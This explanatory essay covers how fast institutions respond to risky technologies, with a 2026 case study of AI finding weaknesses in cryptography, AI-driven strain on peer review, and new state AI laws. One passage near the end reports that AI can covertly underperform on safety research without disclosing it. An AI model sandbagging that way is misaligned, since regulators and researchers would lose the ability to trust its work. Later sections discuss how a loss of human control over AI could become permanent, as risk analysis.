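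The response lag is the time between the first credible warning of a harm and an effective measure against it. If a technology's capability doubles every T years and the lag is L years, then before the measure takes effect the capability grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

Governments agreed to limit CFCs 13 years after the first warning. If a capability doubled every ten years, it would grow about 2.5-fold during a lag that long, and rules written for the original technology might still roughly fit. If the capability doubled every six months, it would grow 64-fold before institutions acted, even if they responded in only three years.

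| Response lag | Doubling time | Growth before the response |
|---|---|---|
| 13 years | 10 years | 2.5 times |
| 3 years | 6 months | 64 times |
| 1 year | 6 months | 4 times |
| 8 months | 6 months | 2.5 times |

Eight months is very fast for a government. The first federal rules on recombinant DNA took almost two years, although the field grew little in that time because of the biologists' pause.

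The arithmetic is sound, but it describes a growing danger only if the doubling continues and harm increases with capability. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams noticed in the 1900s that coal extraction kept doubling, and concluded that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A capability can also grow 64-fold and stay harmless, or become dangerous in a single step.

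A shock can lead institutions to respond faster the next time, as the MERS outbreak did in South Korea. Nielsen expects that disasters involving AI would radically change which safety measures people consider realistic, so he wants researchers to develop ambitious proposals before anyone is ready to adopt them.

But after a shock, people can act quickly without knowing what to do. In 1953 and 1954 three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, broke up in flight. After the second accident, the airline BOAC grounded its Comets. Engineers suspected a fire, made dozens of changes and let the aircraft fly again in March 1954. The third Comet broke up about two weeks later. Investigators established only after that accident that repeated pressurisation had weakened the metal of the cabin. Aircraft designers were able to learn from the Comet because every one of them could be grounded while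 investigators looked for the cause.

### The doubling time of AI task length

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole series of models, but every 130.8 days since 2023.

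If institutions took three years to respond, growth over that time would be about 48-fold on the slower trend and about 330-fold on the faster one. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The trend is more certain than any single model's time horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the faster doubling time, that interval spans about 16 months of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by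 less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Measurement is also getting harder because the best models can do most of the older tasks. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure" in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

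The length of tasks that AI can complete may double at a steady rate without AI's underlying ability improving steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took them 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

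There is more dispute about whether the trend applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from benchmark scores that the best models in September 2026 should have completed 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. He compares this with a task length of about 12 minutes, which he calculates from data on real work in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and about nine minutes from Google data.

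How useful an AI agent is depends largely on how often it needs to succeed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. An agent that succeeds about half the time is useful to a researcher who can check its work, and perhaps to an attacker who can keep trying, but it is a poor replacement for an engineer whose mistakes are expensive.

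Progress is also harder to judge when a computer can't mark the work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Even so, Newsroom America reports that the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. AI may also be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before.

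There is good evidence that AI is improving rapidly at tasks whose results can be checked. But a time horizon measures what AI can do, and nobody has shown that danger doubles at the same rate, so using METR's doubling time in the response-lag formula is only an analogy.

### Changing a technology that people depend on

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that can arise even with slow technologies. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, companies have built factories, people have arranged their lives around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

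By the time scientists could measure the harm from leaded petrol, refineries and high-compression engines had depended on the lead additive for decades. Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that restrictions usually need an organised group to push for them, but the people with a stake in a technology rarely know about it when they could influence it most.

The dilemma is a strong tendency with important exceptions, such as the early warnings about CFCs and recombinant DNA. In both cases, scientists understood enough to suspect a danger they couldn't yet observe.

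Collingridge thought people should expect to make mistakes and choose technologies they can correct. They can keep alternatives available, avoid depending on a single large system, and look for errors while they are still easy to fix.

It can be hard to tell whether a technology is correctable, because people may be unable to live safely without one that is easy to switch off. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) gives the example of stratospheric geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by injecting particles high into the atmosphere to block some sunlight. The scheme looks easy to reverse because the particles would disappear within about five to ten years. But greenhouse gases could keep building up in the meantime. If a war or pandemic then stopped the injections, temperatures would rise rapidly towards where they would have been without the scheme,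 while people were still struggling with the first disaster.

### Castle Bravo and other surprises

Castle Bravo, the 1954 hydrogen bomb test that produced 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, took place at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's designers knew that neutrons would turn one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, into tritium, which fuses with deuterium and releases energy. But fast neutrons also split lithium-7, the form they had expected to be inert:

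⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

The reaction produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause more reactions. Nielsen calculates that the unexpected 9 megatons alone equalled about 600 Hiroshima bombs.

The bomb's yield was 2.5 times what the designers expected, more than an ordinary safety margin, like the one for airliners, would have covered. Fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone, and all 23 crew members fell ill.

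Manhattan Project physicists had considered a far worse surprise, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They judged this extremely unlikely and went ahead with the first test in July 1945. They were right, unlike the weapon designers who misjudged the lithium, but a 1946 report quoted by Baum still conceded that the weak experimental basis "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

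Experts can also wrongly dismiss a technology. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen uses this to show how implausible the bomb was to anyone who didn't know the new physics. He also mentions that researchers accidentally made mousepox, a disease of mice, much more lethal.

These cases are good evidence that capable scientists can miss something dangerous. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because people remember Castle Bravo and forget the thousands of experiments that went roughly as expected. Researchers can limit the damage by scaling up their tests gradually and taking precautions that don't depend on the prediction they are testing. These measures help much less if nobody can contain the first serious surprise.

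### Dual use and the vulnerable world

Knowledge is dual use when it serves harmful ends as readily as beneficial ones. Von Neumann thought this was true of technology in general. Nielsen quotes him as writing that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons.

Developers can try to keep dangerous capabilities out of an AI model. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a model of biology, on about 128,000 genomes but excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants. As a result, the model performs very poorly on human viruses. But the institute released it openly and acknowledged that further training might get around the protection. Nielsen considers this nearly certain, and notes that researchers developing gene therapies have good reasons to do such training.

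As more people gain access to a dangerous technology, the risk of catastrophe grows, even if almost all of them are well-meaning. Suppose each user of a tool has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of misusing it to cause a catastrophe, independently of the others. With 1,000 users, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.01 percent a year. With a million users, it is about 9.5 percent a year, or 63 percent over a decade. With 100 million, a catastrophe is almost certain in the first year.

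*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing something almost everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would choose to cause mass destruction.

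Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball. They require rare materials that states refine at great expense, but Sandberg points out that nobody could have known this beforehand. He thinks that if people could have set off a nuclear chain reaction with household ingredients, civilisation could very plausibly have ended once the method became widely known.

This is a thought experiment, and nobody today knows of such a recipe. The best evidence about motives is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and injured thousands of people. But its biological attacks failed, even though it had money and trained scientists. So there is good evidence for the dual-use problem, but the claim that technology will make mass destruction cheap and easy rests mostly on analogy with nuclear weapons and on predictions about biology and AI.

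Nielsen thinks vulnerability is a matter of degree, so it is a mistake to ask whether the hypothesis is true or false. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but not human extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, though only by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He believes smaller groups could now plausibly cause world-changing destruction through bioengineering. He therefore asks how vulnerable the world is, and whether ideas and institutions can guide what people invent well enough to prevent a catastrophe.

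This version is easier to test, because people can examine particular technologies and defences. It also leaves more room for action, because the danger depends partly on what people have done to prepare. A germ that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune.

The remedies Bostrom discusses include much stronger global governance and, in the extreme case, surveillance of everyone. Nielsen accepts that surveillance has been important in preventing fires, air accidents and nuclear proliferation. But he warns that it gives power to whoever does the watching, and that relying on a trusted authority invites authoritarian rule.

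### Developing defences first

Bostrom also proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it. Sandberg distinguishes safety technologies, which make another technology less harmful, from defences against it and substitutes for it. For example, carbon capture at a coal plant is a safety technology, and a vaccine is a defence.

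The order of inventions can matter a great deal. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that killed huge numbers of people in the Americas.

He finds an early version of the strategy in ancient China, where followers of the philosopher Mozi taught cities how to withstand sieges in order to make aggressive war impractical. The strategy did not bring lasting peace, since the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC.

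It can be hard to tell what counts as a defence. A working missile shield would protect a country from attack, but it might also tempt that country to strike first. Defences can also be hard to fund. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when customers see the harm quickly, as they do in air travel, but badly when the harm appears slowly or falls on other people, as with asbestos and air pollution. He expects many of the dangers from superintelligent AI to be of this second kind. New defences also often need the whole of society to cooperate, so they arrive only as fast as institutions can act.

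Still, societies sometimes pay for expensive protection, as the United States does with fire safety. Nielsen notes that high-containment laboratory space costs very roughly $1,000 per square foot, at most a few times the price of property in San Francisco. He thinks rich societies could afford much safer buildings if biological disasters became common.

Vaccines and fire codes are strong evidence that particular defences work. There is much less evidence that anyone can control the order in which many inventions arrive, and Sandberg's case for doing so relies largely on imagined histories.

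### Races

In *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued that armed forces competing for superiority adopt technologies they don't fully understand. The systems are new, complex and often secret, so accidents and unintended effects are likely. Commanders accept these risks because they are more afraid of falling behind. But one country's accident with a new pathogen or an automated weapon can also harm other countries, so being ahead of a rival doesn't make a country safe.

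A simple model shows why two sensible governments might both take such risks. Suppose they are racing to build a technology. A careful winner has a 1 percent chance of a disastrous accident, and a hasty winner has a 10 percent chance. If both take the same approach, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, but a hasty government beats a careful one 80 percent of the time. These are a government's chances of winning without an accident:

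| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Government is careful** | 49.5% | 19.8% |
| **Government is hasty** | 72% | 45% |

A government improves its odds by being hasty, whatever its rival does. But if both are hasty, each has a 45 percent chance, compared with 49.5 percent if both are careful.

The result changes if governments count the damage from an accident. If each government expected an accident by either side to harm it more than about 14 times as much as winning would benefit it, being careful would be the better choice even against a hasty rival. Convincing governments that an accident would hurt them too can therefore help as much as a treaty.

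There is fairly strong historical evidence that rivalry makes governments accept danger. The United States flew bombers with live hydrogen bombs during the Cold War, and several crashed. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

The comparison with AI is less certain, because companies as well as governments are competing and nobody knows how large the advantage of being first would be. According to Fisher and Severini, the writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be first to build superintelligent machines. They add that simply believing such AI is inevitable creates pressure to build it first. A government that is certain a rival will build a technology has less reason to propose that neither of them build it.

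### Whether development is inevitable

Bostrom has also proposed the technology completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If that is true, restraint can only delay a dangerous capability.

Nielsen rejects this kind of determinism. The number of possible designs grows exponentially as technologies become more complex, so people will invent only a tiny fraction of them, and institutions can influence which ones. Sandberg accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because the conjecture is about capabilities. That is a good reply when many designs provide the same capability. There are countless ways to build an aircraft, for instance, and people could have missed most of them and still achieved flight. Nielsen's argument is stronger for a dangerous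 capability that only a few designs can provide.

Timing is clearly less fixed than the end result. Charles Babbage began designing mechanical calculating engines in the 1820s, but nobody built a working full-scale one to his design until 1991, even though nineteenth-century workshops could probably have made precise enough parts. A delay that long would give institutions plenty of time to prepare.

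Governments have also blocked some technologies. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, which no army had yet used in battle. Most countries forbade human reproductive cloning, which few people wanted. But American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed, because anyone could copy the software and trade on the internet was growing.

From cases like these, Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work under three conditions:

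- The technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, or its use is obvious.
- Few people want it.
- One body can make and enforce the decision.

Bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap and easy to hide, when people have strong reasons to want it, or when many parties have to agree to the ban. None of the bans he examined worked perfectly. He found that open research and commerce are easier to restrain than a technology itself, since most researchers and companies obey the law.

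Advanced AI only partly meets these conditions. Training the most capable models requires huge data centres that are hard to hide, but many companies and governments want the results, and no single body can decide for all of them. A trained model is also a set of files that others can copy. Governments that want to restrict a dangerous model will therefore usually have a much better chance before its release than after it.

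## What artificial intelligence is doing to scientific and regulatory institutions

In 2026, companies used AI systems to find weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. Cryptographers had spent ten years preparing to replace the codes that rely on this mathematics, though they were preparing for quantum computers rather than AI. Their preparation makes cryptography a favourable place to test the fourth premise, that disruptive technologies may overwhelm technical institutions.

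### Why codes need replacing early

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. It relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. In RSA, the best-known system, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers, and an attacker would have to recover them from the product. Many newer systems rely on a similar one-way calculation with points on an elliptic curve.

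In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum mechanics to do certain calculations far faster, could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built one that large. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these methods with ones based on problems that, as far as anyone knows, even a quantum computer couldn't solve quickly.

It would be too late to switch on the day someone breaks the old codes, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's classified networks, warned in an advisory quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Secrets are at risk if

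x + y > z

where x is how many years the information must stay secret, y is how many years it will take to replace the code, and z is how many years remain before someone can break it. Suppose secrets must keep for 10 years, replacement takes 10 years and the code will fail in 15. A message sent under the old code in year 8 should stay secret until year 18, but an attacker who recorded it can read it in year 15. Cutting the replacement time to five years would solve the problem.

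Digital signatures, which show that a message or a piece of software comes from its supposed source, are slightly less urgent to replace. A forger has to break the signature scheme while people still rely on it, so old recordings are no use. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that this is why engineers have adopted post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys faster than post-quantum signatures.

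### From the 2016 call to the 2024 standards

In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers worldwide to propose post-quantum designs. It received 82 proposals and accepted 69 as complete. Rival teams then spent years publicly trying to break them. The process was deliberately slow because nobody can prove outright that such a design is secure. Cryptographers trust one only after capable people have tried hard to break it and failed.

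Researchers broke some designs late in the selection process. In February 2022, one researcher broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist among the digital signature schemes, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer, two others broke SIKE, which had survived three rounds, in about an hour. Neither design was protecting much of importance yet, so the failures did little harm.

NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, nearly eight years after the call. ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The third, also for signatures, uses different mathematics. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM, in case someone found a flaw in the lattice-based method, and expected to finish that standard in 2027.

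After a standard is published, systems still have to adopt it. Ryan reports that by late 2026 most web servers and browsers supported ML-KEM, as did the messaging services Signal and iMessage. Governments were much further behind. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that an executive order of June 2026 required US agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods by 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures, and all remaining systems by 2035. But Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition.

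### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a proposed signature scheme in a second NIST competition, which began in 2022. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used one of them to attack it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of Claude Mythos Preview worked together, reading the literature and running experiments. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

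The attack used a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. It cut the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended, and short keys were one of its attractions. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising the work was not an expert in lattice cryptography.

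The institutions handled the attack on HAWK well. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about it in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). No working system used HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything. The competition existed to find such flaws, and AI made it better at finding them.

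The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly have been better, because companies and governments were already replacing their codes and AI could test the new ones before everyone depended on them. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers know.

### The lattice results

The next results concerned standards already in use. On 16 November Anthropic sent drafts of several papers on lattices to outside cryptographers and the US government, and it published them on 30 November. The main one describes a quantum algorithm that attacks the kind of lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

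The algorithm is quasi-polynomial, which means that its cost grows much more slowly than exponentially as the lattice gets larger. An attack of this kind can still be useless at the sizes people actually use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes n^(16 log₂ n) steps, where n measures the size of the lattice's building blocks:

| n | Old attack | New attack |
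|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1024 |
| 1,024 | 2^1024 | 2^1600 |
| 4,096 | 2^4096 | 2^2304 |

The new attack is far worse at n = 256 and far better at n = 4,096. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by using more blocks, so they are at the safe end of the table. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits.

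The group still expected others to improve the attack soon and couldn't tell whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. It advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum codes, because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far less effort. It also recommended combining codes based on different mathematics and building systems that let engineers replace any one code quickly. Anthropic's other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, a slower alternative that gives attackers fewer patterns to exploit.

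The review was quick and good, but the cryptographers had to organise it in a hurry. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group's 21 members announced its formation amid days of rumours that an AI company had broken the internet's encryption. Ryan thought it would take weeks or months to work out what the results meant for the standards. Two more announcements followed within the week.

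### Weaknesses in codes already in use

On 2 December the NSA told operators of sensitive US government systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum codes. In a joint statement with two other US cybersecurity offices, it said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some codes now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies backed faster migration the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

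Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a few more details in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some codes that protect the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and were withholding their methods. Both companies now intend to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum codes in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the post-quantum standards.

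The companies didn't name any algorithms, so outsiders had to guess. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects the main clues. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. A source he trusted told the security expert Bruce Schneier that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, had been "broken". Cryptographers use that word for any attack that beats the security a code is supposed to provide, even one too slow to use. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

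### What went well and what people had to hurry

The most important success was that a replacement existed. Because NIST had started in 2016, officials could tell people to adopt a published standard that many browsers already supported. A competition started in December 2026 and run at the same speed would not have produced new standards until 2034. Two competing companies also reported dangerous findings to the government before publishing anything about them.

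Luck contributed a good deal, because NIST chose its new codes to resist quantum computers, and they happen to rest on different mathematics from the codes in which AI found weaknesses. If a practical attack had instead worked against lattice-based codes such as ML-KEM, NIST would have had no finished standard to replace ML-KEM, because HQC wasn't ready. Systems that combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, as many browsers do, would have had to rely on the elliptic curve alone.

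Organisations now have to rush their migration from the old codes. Engineers first have to find every place where an organisation uses them, including equipment that nobody can update. NIST (2026) asked organisations to accelerate "aggressively" and, according to Soghoian, will soon issue a faster timetable for retiring the old standards. Soghoian fears that haste will bring a repeat of the software repairs before 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and with failures in important systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asked organisations with sensitive data to move faster but recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

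Communication went badly too. NIST, which sets civilian standards, published one short statement on 3 December and named no affected algorithms. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later the companies confirmed that they had found real weaknesses, though not an immediate threat. There is a good reason for secrecy, since a published attack would help criminals before most systems have changed. But officials were asking thousands of organisations to do expensive work without showing them why, and the silence drew attention to the subject, much as the disappearance of papers on fission did in the 1940s.

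The government may also restrict the research itself. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the NSA is considering sweeping limits on AI companies. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, these could include security clearances for sensitive work and measures to stop commercial users from finding weaknesses with AI. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the agency has already halted the companies' cryptography research and wants a "first look" at any later findings.

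There is a reasonable case for limiting who can use a commercial model to attack codes, but a weaker one for stopping the companies' own research. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could too. The argument serves the companies' interests, but Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK support it, because in each case friendly attackers found the flaw before the code was widely used.

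### Reviewing research

Scientific journals and conferences rely on volunteers to review papers before publication, and AI has made papers much easier to write. For example, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. *STOC 2027 Submissions* (2026), the public list for the 2027 edition, contained 1,665 in November. If every paper needed three reviews, the number of reviews would rise from about 2,400 to almost 5,000.

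The organisers had seen trouble coming. In *STOC 2027* (2026), the programme committee explained that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them, and announced experimental rules:

- Nobody may submit more than five papers.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- An author of each paper has to explain the work in a video.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

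The committee is using the rules to put more of the burden on authors. Authors who can't follow a proof will struggle to explain it on video, and those who submit a careless paper do so under their own names. Submissions still doubled, though AI may not be responsible for the whole increase, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules. *How Will We Judge?*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), describes a similar limit that a group of theory professors has proposed for hiring. They want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

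AI can also make checking easier. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then verifies every step. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, and published a proof that Lean had checked. Referees might once have spent months checking a result of that importance. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

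How much this helps depends on the kind of result. An attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic had more trouble checking another result from the same project, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They weren't experts in cryptography, which explains some of the delay.

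A formal proof would have removed part of that work, but Green warns in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that such proofs depend heavily on the theorem's wording. A computer can confirm that a statement follows from its assumptions, but a human expert often still has to decide whether it is the statement people care about. A committee also can't use a proof checker to decide which of 1,665 papers are worth reading.

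### AI companies and the laws that apply to them

Regulators face a harder problem because AI now does much of the work of building the technology they have to follow. Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a company securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February.

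METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. These figures don't mean that AI is improving 45 times as fast, because code is only one part of progress. But the share of research that Claude leads changed enormously in six months, and few legislatures can pass a law in that time.

Lawmakers have been active all the same. The main measures of 2026 differ a good deal in what they require and when:

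| Measure | What it asks for | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
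| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal | A global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight | Agreement by November 2027 |

The state laws apply to large developers of the most capable models. New York's covers those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company of that size could easily afford the fine, so the law's effect will depend more on publicity and on companies' wish to keep regulators' trust.

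Illinois's audits are the strongest requirement, because outsiders will check what a company says about itself. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes them in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first any state has required of these developers. The first audit will come at least 17 months after the governor signed the law in July 2026. In that time, AI time horizons would grow about 16-fold if METR's faster trend continues.

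The three laws mainly make companies document and disclose what they do. A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours applies equally well to models that don't exist yet, while a ban on a particular kind of model might be obsolete within a year. The comparison of speeds can hide this advantage. Reports help officials detect a problem, but someone still has to understand the report, decide what to do and have the authority to do it before the model has spread.

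International commitments are weaker. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call sets no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), which would be fast for a treaty.

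Regulators and companies could use AI to keep up, as the STOC committee lets its reviewers do. They would have to check the results carefully, because AI can underperform on safety research without disclosing it, as OpenAI (2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*.

### Adapting or already behind

An optimist can point out that no institution in these three fields collapsed in 2026. Cryptographers assessed a difficult set of papers in two weeks. The STOC committee rewrote its rules in time for its next conference, and three American states passed laws on a technology that most legislators had barely heard of five years earlier. Some confusion is normal after a shock and doesn't show that an institution has failed.

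A pessimist would reply that people were catching up in nearly every case. The NSA changed its advice after AI companies brought it the findings, and the two companies with the best information about AI had planned to finish migrating years too late. Anthropic writes that within one year language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. A standards body can complete perhaps one round of a competition in that time.

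The evidence best fits the optimistic reading in cryptography and the pessimistic one in AI regulation, and the difference seems to come more from preparation than speed. NIST was no faster than other public bodies, but it began early, for a danger it could describe precisely, and it produced an alternative to switch to. Research review falls in between, since conferences can change their rules every year but can't quickly train more experts. AI regulators started late and have no tested alternative to offer if a widely used model turns out to be unsafe.

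Even in cryptography the result isn't settled. The old codes will protect a great deal of information for years, and organisations may not replace them before someone else finds the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves about seven months. Most hospitals, banks and local governments have less money and fewer specialists, and they don't know what the companies found.

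## Whether a loss of control could become permanent

People have often corrected long-term mistakes late, as they did with CFCs and leaded petrol. Late correction works only while people can still detect the mistake and have the power to change course.

If people have a 2 percent chance each year of correcting a serious mistake, they have about an 87 percent chance of correcting it within a century (1 − 0.98^100) and will almost certainly do so eventually. But if the yearly chance halved every decade because the people harmed kept losing influence, the chance of the mistake ever being corrected would be only about 33 percent. A loss of control could therefore become permanent without a sudden disaster.

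### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out well. It counts as evolutionary if the most powerful actors would have picked something very different had they been able to decide together. Competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections, doesn't count. The argument runs as follows:

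1. Some practices give an economic or military advantage to whoever adopts them, even if few people like the results.
2. Groups that refuse them have to give in eventually, or lose ground to groups that don't refuse.
3. It is hard to see what could relieve this pressure except a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or defences good enough for a community to ignore its rivals.
4. The world may end up with none of these.

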